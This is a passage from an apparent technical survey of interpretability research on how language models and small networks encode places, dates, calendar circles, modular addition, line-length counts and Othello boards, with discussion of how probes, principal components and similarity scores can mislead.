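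Researchers still use the compression score to compare training methods. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once raises the score for networks trained on shortest paths. Such a gain could mean that the network has learned more of the map, or that it tracks its position better on a map it already had. The difference matters for improving the network further, because a network without a map probably needs rides that cover more of the city's turns, while the random-walk network would more likely benefit from practice on long rides to distant destinations.

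## Maps and circles read out of language models

A linear probe could recover latitude and longitude from the taxi network, which had seen only lists of turns. Large language models contain similar information about the whole world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of about 40,000 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, through Meta's Llama-2 models. They fitted a linear probe to predict each place's coordinates from the residual stream at the last token of its name. They did the same for places within the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of date. The table shows the R² for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on names left out of the fitting. The flexible probe is a small neural network with 256 neurons.

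| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Flexible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Date of a newspaper headline | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The flexible probe did hardly any better than the linear one, so most of the information it can find is already in linear form. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whenever it processes the name. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*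 (2026) reports that times and places can also be read from the vectors some models output, without access to their inner layers.

### Circles and curves

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Two of the models they studied also use such circles in calendar arithmetic. Historical years form an open curve, with neighbouring years close together.

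Judged by its match to the world, a circle is a good code for the months, since December is as close to January as June is to July. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) get the same shapes from a table of word counts, so the circle does not by itself show that the model has worked out how the calendar goes.

### From word counts to waves

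Their theory is about word embeddings, the word vectors that methods such as GloVe learn only from which words occur near which. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j turn up together within a short stretch of text. The table contains a score for every pair of words:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they do so three times as often. It is always between −2 and 2.

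Training word embeddings approximately finds vectors whose products reproduce these scores. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they keep only the strongest patterns in the table. Each pattern is an eigenvector of M, a list of values, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales. The rescaling factor λ measures the pattern's strength. Each coordinate of the embedding is one pattern multiplied by √λ.

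Karkada and colleagues then assume that the score of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February should appear together about as often as November and December, after adjusting for how common each word is. C(d) denotes the score of two months d months apart, and month number m is at an angle of 30° × m.

Take the pattern cos(30°m). To multiply it by M, we replace each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve values, using the scores as weights. The month d places later and the month d places earlier get the same weight, C(d), and their values add up to

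cos(30°(m + d)) + cos(30°(m − d)) = 2 cos(30°d) cos(30°m).

The factor 2 cos(30°d) is the same for every month, so each such pair contributes a fixed multiple of cos(30°m). The whole sum is therefore a multiple of cos(30°m) too, which makes this wave an eigenvector. The same goes for the sine, and for waves that go round k times a year instead of once. Their strength is

λ_k = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(30°k) + … + C(5) cos(150°k)] + C(6) cos(180°k).

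Suppose a month's score with itself is 0.64 and the score halves with each further month, down to 0.01 for months half a year apart. Then λ₁ is 1.27, λ₂ is 0.63, and the faster waves are weaker still. (There is also a constant pattern, but it gives every month the same value and disappears when we subtract the average.) The two strongest coordinates of month m are

0.46 cos(30°m) and 0.46 sin(30°m),

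where 0.46 is √(2 × 1.27/12). January lies at 30°, February at 60° and December at 360°, so the months are twelve points on a circle, 30° apart. Neighbours are 0.24 from each other and opposite months 0.92. The next two coordinates go round twice a year with a radius of 0.32, which puts January and July in the same spot. If we add one of these coordinates as a height, the circle bends up and down twice, into the saddle shape of a Pringle. Researchers had already seen this shape in language models.

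Slow waves dominate because the scores fall off smoothly with distance. Years work much the same way, except that the last year does not lead back to the first, so the waves no longer fit a whole number of times into the period. Together the waves trace an open curve, and the faster ones add ripples to it.

The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude. Enough waves of different speeds, added with the right weights, produce almost any smooth function of position, including a straight line from west to east. For an idealised grid, Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the probe's squared error that shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of coordinates the probe uses and D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving that limit takes twice as many coordinates on a timeline and four times as many on a map.

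### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 3.4 million English Wikipedia articles and compared them with activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The scores for months and for years depended mainly on distance, and fell roughly exponentially as distance grew. Both the embeddings and Gemma showed the predicted circle for months and curve for years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers computed the patterns that would follow if scores depended only on the distance between states, and found similar patterns in the embeddings and in Gemma. They made much of this comparison by eye. The theory predicts the relative strength of the waves better than their overall size.

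Some departures from the theory show what the codes respond to. "May" lies off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma it also begins off the circle, but it moves into place over the layers if the prompt makes clear that it means the month. A theory of fixed word vectors can't describe that movement. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Gemma's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar because its tokenizer splits years into single digits. For the states, the strongest pattern in Gemma's activations separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and the researchers left that pattern out of their comparison.

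A model may also fill only part of the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested this on excerpts of web text that each ended with a day of the week. It found no systematic movement into the gaps between days, such as the shift towards Tuesday that one might expect from a phrase like "late at night on Monday". To look for such movement, the researchers swapped the final day for each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removed anything the preceding words did to all the days alike. Most of the preceding words' effect was shared in this way. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. That may hold in some settings, but in ordinary text the weekday circle seems to be seven separate points.

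### Months that never meet

In one test, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence that seems to produce the circle of months. In their abstract, they describe removing all sentences in which two months occur together. According to their appendix, they instead edited the table, setting the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, built from the edited table, still placed the months in a circle in the right order.

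The information had to come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. January and February end up close together because they occur near similar words, even if they never occur near each other. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover their order. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not recover it.

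To explain this, Karkada and colleagues assume a hidden variable t, the time of year, that affects many words at once. Each word i has a season t_i in which it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. So the distance rule, which they had assumed at first, follows from the existence of a shared cause. The strength of the seasonal waves grows with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only the 144 entries for pairs of months. With thousands of seasonal words, it hardly matters.

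The circle also depends on the number of dimensions. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the whole edited table, including the zeros between months, and the circle would disappear. A smaller embedding preserves the broad seasonal pattern but loses such details. The test shows that the circle doesn't depend on the scores between months, at least in word embeddings. However, deleting real sentences would also have removed some co-occurrences of months with words like "ski", and nobody trained a language model on text altered in this way.

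### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by the same amount is only one kind of symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, consider any group of operations that leaves the scores unchanged, so that

M_{g·x, g·y} = M_{x, y}

for every operation g and all words x and y. They prove that the symmetry then fixes a catalogue of possible coordinates, and the text determines only which of them are strong. For the months, the catalogue consists of the waves described above. In a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia, neighbouring months lay a median of 31° apart, against the predicted 30°.

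Their second case is the 24 major and minor chords in music. Transposition shifts all the notes of a chord by the same interval, and inversion turns the chord upside down, swapping major and minor. Storan and colleagues counted how often each pair of chords occurs close together in 371 Bach chorales. They then replaced scores that should be equal under these operations with their average. This cut the table of scores from 300 independent numbers to 19, which still accounted for 82 per cent of the variation.

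The strongest coordinates formed the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used, and the predicted positions matched the actual ones almost perfectly (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). In this plane, moving a chord up by one semitone turns it by 150°, so chords a semitone apart are far from each other. Moving it up by a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050°. That is 30° short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours. The symmetry allows several such circles, and this one was the strongest because of how Bach used chords. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had nearly the same arrangement.

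The third case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found earlier in 2026 that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when asked which are close together. If scores depend only on the angle between two objects, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, the counterpart of waves on the surface of a ball. The three slowest harmonics give the sphere itself, and there should also be faster ones, which Storan and colleagues found in the predicted order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the best-matching dimensions agreed with the true positions with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects.

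Storan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text, but the evidence there is weaker. They searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose word counts correlated with positions in the sky. These gave a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Because they chose the books for this correlation, they were almost guaranteed to find some similarity. The result shows that some stargazing guides contain a rough map of the sky in their word counts, but it doesn't show that Mistral learned its map that way. They found no such map in the 17 million words of Wikipedia. They estimate that matching the model's accuracy would take 32 to 64 times as much text as the four guides contain, which a large training set could well include. They also stress that their theorems cover word embeddings, and that how far the theorems apply to a language model's activations is an empirical question.

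### Two readings of the same circle

These results can be seen as deflating. Compressing a table of word counts is enough to produce the circle, the curve and the map, so Li and colleagues' warning about countries and capitals also applies to all three. Text can even encode the layout of a fictional place, as Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported in 2012 for Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*.

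Statistics on which names occur together explain the shape of these maps more completely than their detail. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, earlier maps recovered from word statistics covered a few hundred well-known cities, and the correlations were fairly weak. Karkada and colleagues' geographical comparison covers 48 states. Neither result is close to locating 40,000 places with an R² of 0.91, as has been done with a language model. The language model may therefore do much more than summarise which names occur together, but it also has far more text to work with, and nobody has yet separated the two effects.

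On the other reading, a code that mirrors the word statistics also mirrors the part of the world that produced them. Cold weather makes people ski in December, and then they write about it, so the season is a hidden variable behind the word counts. It affects so much of the vocabulary that the circle remains even after the months' own scores are removed.

The second reading seems right about where the structure comes from, and it fits the world standard as Li and colleagues define it, which allows the network to get its information about the world through text. But the code reflects the viewpoint of the people who wrote the text. "Ski" goes with December in these counts, although December is summer in New Zealand. The sphere of stars shows the sky as seen from Earth, where two neighbouring stars may be hundreds of light years apart. Testing whether a model goes beyond its text requires cases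 where the text and the facts disagree, as in Williams's example of Sydney and Canberra. Finding a circle of months doesn't test this, because the text and the calendar agree about the months, and it doesn't show whether later steps use the circle.

### What a probe can supply by itself

A probe can also supply a shape that isn't in the activations, just as it supplied Oslo's longitude in the invented example. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could happen with their own map.

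Suppose a model has one direction for each country, active for every place in that country, and no information about where countries are. A linear probe for latitude can give the direction for Japan a weight of 36, the one for France 46, and so on. The probe would place both Sapporo (43° N) and Naha (26° N) at 36° N, but it would look accurate over the whole world. The model would represent only which country each city is in, and the probe would have learned the layout of the countries from the coordinates it was trained on.

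Testing on new cities doesn't expose this, because the probe was trained on other cities in the same countries. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of training. For each place, they measured what share of other places the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. The figure for the largest model was 7 per cent in the ordinary test and 16 per cent for places in countries left out of training. For boroughs of New York, it rose from 26 to 43 per cent, which is close to guessing. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the layout, since its activations could also have directions for larger regions that cross borders.

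A variant of the random-label control would check this more directly by keeping every city in its country but moving the countries to random positions. If a probe did almost as well on this scrambled map, it would be reading little more than each city's country. This control matters even for linear probes, since those for Llama-2 have between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each coordinate.

A probe study also needs an untrained network as a baseline, like the one Ehrlich and colleagues used. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give a more extreme case in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their networks had to report, among other things, the value of one of their inputs. A linear probe could read this value with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the last hidden layer of a network with random weights.

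Place names raise the same problem. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world collection came with a state or province, and they rewrote these in forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County". A network that had learned nothing could still pass on traces of "Iowa" to the last token, and a probe could turn those into a rough location. (Untrained networks are also a useful check on sparse autoencoders.)

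### Easy features take up more room

Even a genuine, well-tested feature may say little about what a network mostly does. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to report two properties at once. The easy one was the value of a single input, A. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

easy = A, hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

If A is 0 and the other four are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the easy answer is 0 and the hard answer is 1, because the sum is 3. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly, also on new inputs, and each property mattered for exactly one output. The researchers then asked how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each property accounted for. For a property f, let φ be the activations with their average subtracted, and φ_f the best linear prediction of φ from f alone. The share is

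R²_f = 1 − |φ − φ_f|² / |φ|², averaged over inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues later discussed these experiments in *Representation biases*, where they put the share at over 50 per cent for the easy property and around 5 per cent for the hard one. Despite its small share, the representation of the hard property still affected the network's answers. By pushing the activations along the direction for either property, the researchers could flip the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the other. Flipping the answers about the hard property took a smaller push.

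Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy properties first, and these keep growing in the activations while the network learns the hard ones. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained networks on the hard property first. The rest arises because a network can compute an odd-or-even sum in many ways, which leave different intermediate results in the activations. The gap closed when the researchers trained the hard property first and also counted every trace of the 16 possible combinations of W, X, Y and Z.

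How much room a property takes up in a network's internal code depends on more than its simplicity. Properties that were rare in the training data took up less room than common ones. In transformers, properties that the network had to report early in its output took up more room than those it reported later. In some image networks, an object's shape took up more room than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. So an investigator can't correct for the bias with a fixed rule.

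The bias affects any method that looks for the largest variation first. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often plot the first two. In these networks, such a plot shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and no trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced a network's activations to their two main components, the network still computed the easy property perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Gurnee and Tegmark treat the appearance of place and date within the first dozen or so components as support for their map. This is good evidence that the information is prominent but much weaker evidence that it is important.

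Similarity scores have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis takes two networks, lists the distances between their activations for every pair of inputs, and calculates the correlation between the two lists. Suppose a network computes an easy property and a hard one, storing the easy one as +3 or −3 and the hard one as +1 or −1. Of the four kinds of input, two that differ only in the hard property are 2 apart, two that differ only in the easy one are 6 apart, and two that differ in both are 6.3 apart. In a second network that stores only the easy property, as +3 or −3, these distances are 0, 6 and 6, and the correlation with the first network is 0.998. In a third that stores only the hard property, as +1 or −1, they are 2, 0 and 2, and the correlation is −0.44. The score makes the first network look almost identical to the second and unlike the third, although it computes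 both properties.

Trained networks gave equally odd results. Two networks that had learned the same two hard properties could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Using angles instead of ordinary distances to measure similarity made little difference.

Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually use probes or principal components to choose what to intervene on, so they may never test a feature that accounts for little of the variance in the network's activity. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, researchers would soon notice the omission because half of the network's answers would remain unexplained. Nobody has a full list of what a language model computes, so researchers can't measure how much of its computation they have left unexplained.

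## Codes traced into the computation that uses them

For a few tasks, researchers have traced a code into the later steps that use it, so they can ask why the code has its particular shape. The best-studied of these tasks is arithmetic on a clock face.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero after reaching a fixed number, as hours do after twelve. A shift that starts at seven and lasts eight hours ends at three, because 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. On a clock face each hour takes up 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

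Early in 2023, Neel Nanda and others reported that a small transformer had learned to add in this way. The network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each token, so nothing tells it that 8 comes after 7. After training on sums modulo p, it places the number a on a circle at

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

where k is a whole number (1 for an ordinary clock). Later steps multiply these coordinates together, using the rule

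cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and its counterpart for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. They trained two one-layer transformers on sums modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs. The other always gave both numbers equal attention, so it could only average their positions.

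On a clock face, the midpoint between 7 (210°) and 8 (240°) lies slightly inside the circle, at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, or 90° after a full turn, which is the position of 3. Doubling also works when the midpoint lies opposite the average of the two angles. The midpoint between 1 (30°) and 8 (240°) is at 315°, and doubling it gives 630°, or 270° after a full turn, which is the position of 9. This doubling requires only absolute values, which a transformer's ordinary neurons compute easily.

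The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite give a weak signal, so the Pizza's score has an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. The score for the correct answer should depend on the difference a − b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. On a scale where 0 means the difference determines the score and 1 means it is irrelevant, the network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention got 0.85.

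Each network used several circles with different values of k. When the researchers left the fixed-attention network only one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. This network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. Accuracy rose because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

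Both algorithms start from the same circular code, so finding the circles does not reveal how the network adds. The circles also show that a code can fit a calculation without placing similar things together. On one circle, k was 17, so 1 is seventeen steps from 0, and the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52. This circle poorly reflects which numbers are close in size, but addition works equally well on it because adding b always means turning by 17b steps. The code mirrors how the numbers add, which is the relation the task uses.

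### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 7 + 8 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3, so 7 + 8 equals 3 modulo 12.

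Since 59 is prime, it can't be split exactly like this. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron is active only when the answer lies in a certain stretch of one circle, and the correct answer is where the stretches from several circles overlap. The number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler ones, but accepted that quite different circuits could implement the same general method.

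Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claimed that the circuits are the same too. They start from the finding that each neuron after the attention step receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ between neurons. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, we can rewrite this input as

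cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

The neurons then depend on a and b only through the sum of their positions, which is twice the midpoint, as in the Pizza. The midpoints of all pairs of numbers fill a disc. In a true Clock, all pairs of numbers with the same sum would instead map to one point on the rim.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and examined a group of neurons that shared a circle. The inputs to these neurons formed a disc almost identical to the one in a Pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

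This is good evidence against the original account of what the attention step does in that network. But the networks' outputs still differ in the ways Zhong and colleagues measured. With only one circle left, the Pizza network failed when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, and the supposed Clock network didn't. Two networks can share a shape at one step and process it differently afterwards. Whether they use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and predicting errors requires more detail than predicting the number of circles.

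Even in these tiny networks, one step, the doubling of the angle, long remained unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step by trying all possible inputs. This establishes what the neurons compute together but not how.

### Moving around the calendar

Language models also place weekdays and months on circles, and word statistics can explain why these shapes form. To test whether a model uses them, Engels and colleagues replaced activations with positions on the weekday circle. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark ran a similar test in 2025 on numbers, which lie on a helix. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), both studies produced orderly changes in the answers, but on narrow tasks and without a general account of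 how the code's shape relates to the output.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether moving an activation along such a curve has a different effect from moving it in a straight line. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, such as "What is four days after Monday?", and about months, letters and people's ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They also averaged the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers and fitted a second curve through those.

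For weekdays, both curves were loops with the days in order. The model gave most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbours, so its output for Tuesday was more like its output for Wednesday than its output for Friday.

The researchers then replaced the activation with each of 50 points on a straight or curved path from one answer to another, and recorded the model's output each time. On a circle of seven days, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday lies less than a quarter of the radius from the centre. As with opposite numbers in the Pizza, a point near the centre contains little information about the day. On the straight path, the probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. On the curved path, the most likely day changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday,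 then Thursday.

To compare the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs departed from those the model gives without any edit. The distance between two lists of probabilities p and q was

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

which is 0 if the lists are identical and increases as they overlap less. They took the distance from each output to the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs and added it up over the path. The table also shows how well two measures of distance between activations predicted distances along the output curve.

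| | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and using a computer to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve with an R² between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

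The experiment shows that the last few layers respond to position on the curve, but not that the model adds days by moving around a circle, because the activations may already contain the answer by layer 28 of 32. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled outputs directly and left the intermediate quantities of a calculation for later work. Straight lines are also a weak comparison, since they pass through activations unlike any that the model normally produces.

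Another of their experiments makes it harder to attribute the shape entirely to training data. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama the words visited by a random walk on it. The model's activations formed a curved version of the grid. Moving the activations in one direction along the fitted surface changed the row the model predicted but barely changed the column. The training text can't have contained this grid, although the model could still have used the statistics of the prompt.

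Their result for a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley is less informative. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines, but the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the activations' distances to the average activation for each position, so they partly built in the agreement. The images are more independent evidence, because they show the car moving smoothly up the hill on the curved path and blurring on the straight one.

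### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, traces a curved code through several steps of a calculation. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" still fits after a space, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51. The model doesn't receive the length of any token or the width of the page as input, so it has to compute both.

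The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's early activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of its variance in six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but linear probes can also succeed on curved codes, as they do with years, so this result doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

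To determine whether a line is nearly full, the model compares the count with the width of the previous line, which it stores at the line break. Its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, do this by multiplying two codes. If each code were a single number, the product would grow with both numbers and would not indicate when to break the line. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, while a count of 60 and a width of 80 give 4,800, although the second line has more room left.

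Placing counts and widths on a circle solves this problem. In a simplified version, each character takes up 2°, so a count of 42 lies at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. Multiplying the matching coordinates of two positions and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. If a head first turns the count by 10°, the angle is 6° and the result is 0.995. A count of 72 and a width of 80 give the same angle and result. For a count of 20 and a width of 50, the angle is 50° and the result drops to 0.64. The head therefore responds to the space left, whatever the width.

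Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align the codes for count and width. In the residual stream, these codes have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head rotates them so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A head chosen at random from the same layer showed almost no such alignment. Several heads use different offsets because one head alone can confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, while their summed outputs separate all the values.

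A single circle puts neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish. If the circle has a radius of 1 and each character moves 2° around it, neighbouring counts are only 0.035 apart. A second circle that turns five times as fast would separate them by 0.17. The extra bends in the real curve have a similar effect. A straight line could separate 150 counts only if the largest had enormous activations, which transformers handle badly.

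These bends don't by themselves prove that the code serves a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues simulated points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled all the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve without computing anything. Fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions is enough to produce the ripples. The evidence that the model uses the curve comes from the attention heads that rotate it.

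In late layers, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next. It stores these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so each combination is like a point on a graph, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. A boundary calculated from averages predicted line breaks in real text with a ranking score of 0.91. Some errors occur because the model doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

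The researchers confirmed the main steps by intervening on the model. Removing the six dimensions that encode the count harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the code for 42 characters with the codes for other counts changed the model's decision about "aluminum".

The trace also helped them find a new kind of error. Some counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to "@@", which marks positions in a format for listing changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few very disruptive ones mostly came from code. A probe for the count would not have led them to try these symbols.

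The curve is in order because numbers in the world are, with 42 between 41 and 43. Its bends depend on the network, which has limited room and compares quantities by turning and multiplying. If we judged the code only by its likeness to a number line, we would count the bends as a distortion, even though they are its most useful property.

### Mine and yours in Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves.

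The researchers looked for the board inside the network with non-linear probes, which classified squares as black, white or empty with up to 98.7 per cent accuracy, while linear probes reached only 75 per cent. When they edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that couldn't arise in a real game. They concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly.

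In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network, but labelled discs "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent instead of "black" and "white". Accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent, while a linear probe of an untrained network never exceeded 37 per cent.

The choice of labels matters because converting "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white" takes a multiplication. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, the product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add these two numbers with any weights, but it can't multiply them. It can still recognise empty squares, which are the same under both sets of labels. On average, a little under half of the board is empty during a game, so a probe that recognised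 the empty squares and guessed the colours would score about 73 per cent, close to what the linear probes achieved.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that the rule for legal moves depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. If discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", a single rule covers both players: an empty square, then one or more of "yours", then "mine". Labelling them by colour would require the network to have two versions of every pattern and switch between them at each turn. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same result for networks trained on chess, where linear probes also worked for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

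Labeling Othello discs as black or white describes the board as well as labeling them as the current player's or the opponent's, so comparing the labels with the board alone gives no reason to prefer either set. The task favors the second set, because the same rule for legal moves then applies on every turn. OthelloGPT also seems to build the board in these terms, since some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

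Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this code by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 positions. Without an edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors. Changing a disc's owner with the linear directions reduced the average to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier non-linear method. Removing a disc with the linear directions left an average of 0.02 errors.

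The network also has a way to reach its answer without using the board. From about the 30th move, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. By then most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. Yet editing the board in the second half of the game still cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network runs several circuits at once, or computes a quick first answer and then refines it with the board.

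### A board built from local rules

A person would update the board after every move, which takes up to 60 steps in a row. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, too few for that. It also can't start from its finished board for the previous move, because that board appears only in late layers, and early layers can't use the output of late ones.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from the summer of 2024, presents evidence that the network combines many rules about small parts of the board. One rule applies when a player has moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's code for B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This is often right, because the move may have captured the discs in between, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. The state of a square in the code often changes back and forth between layers, as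 this account predicts.

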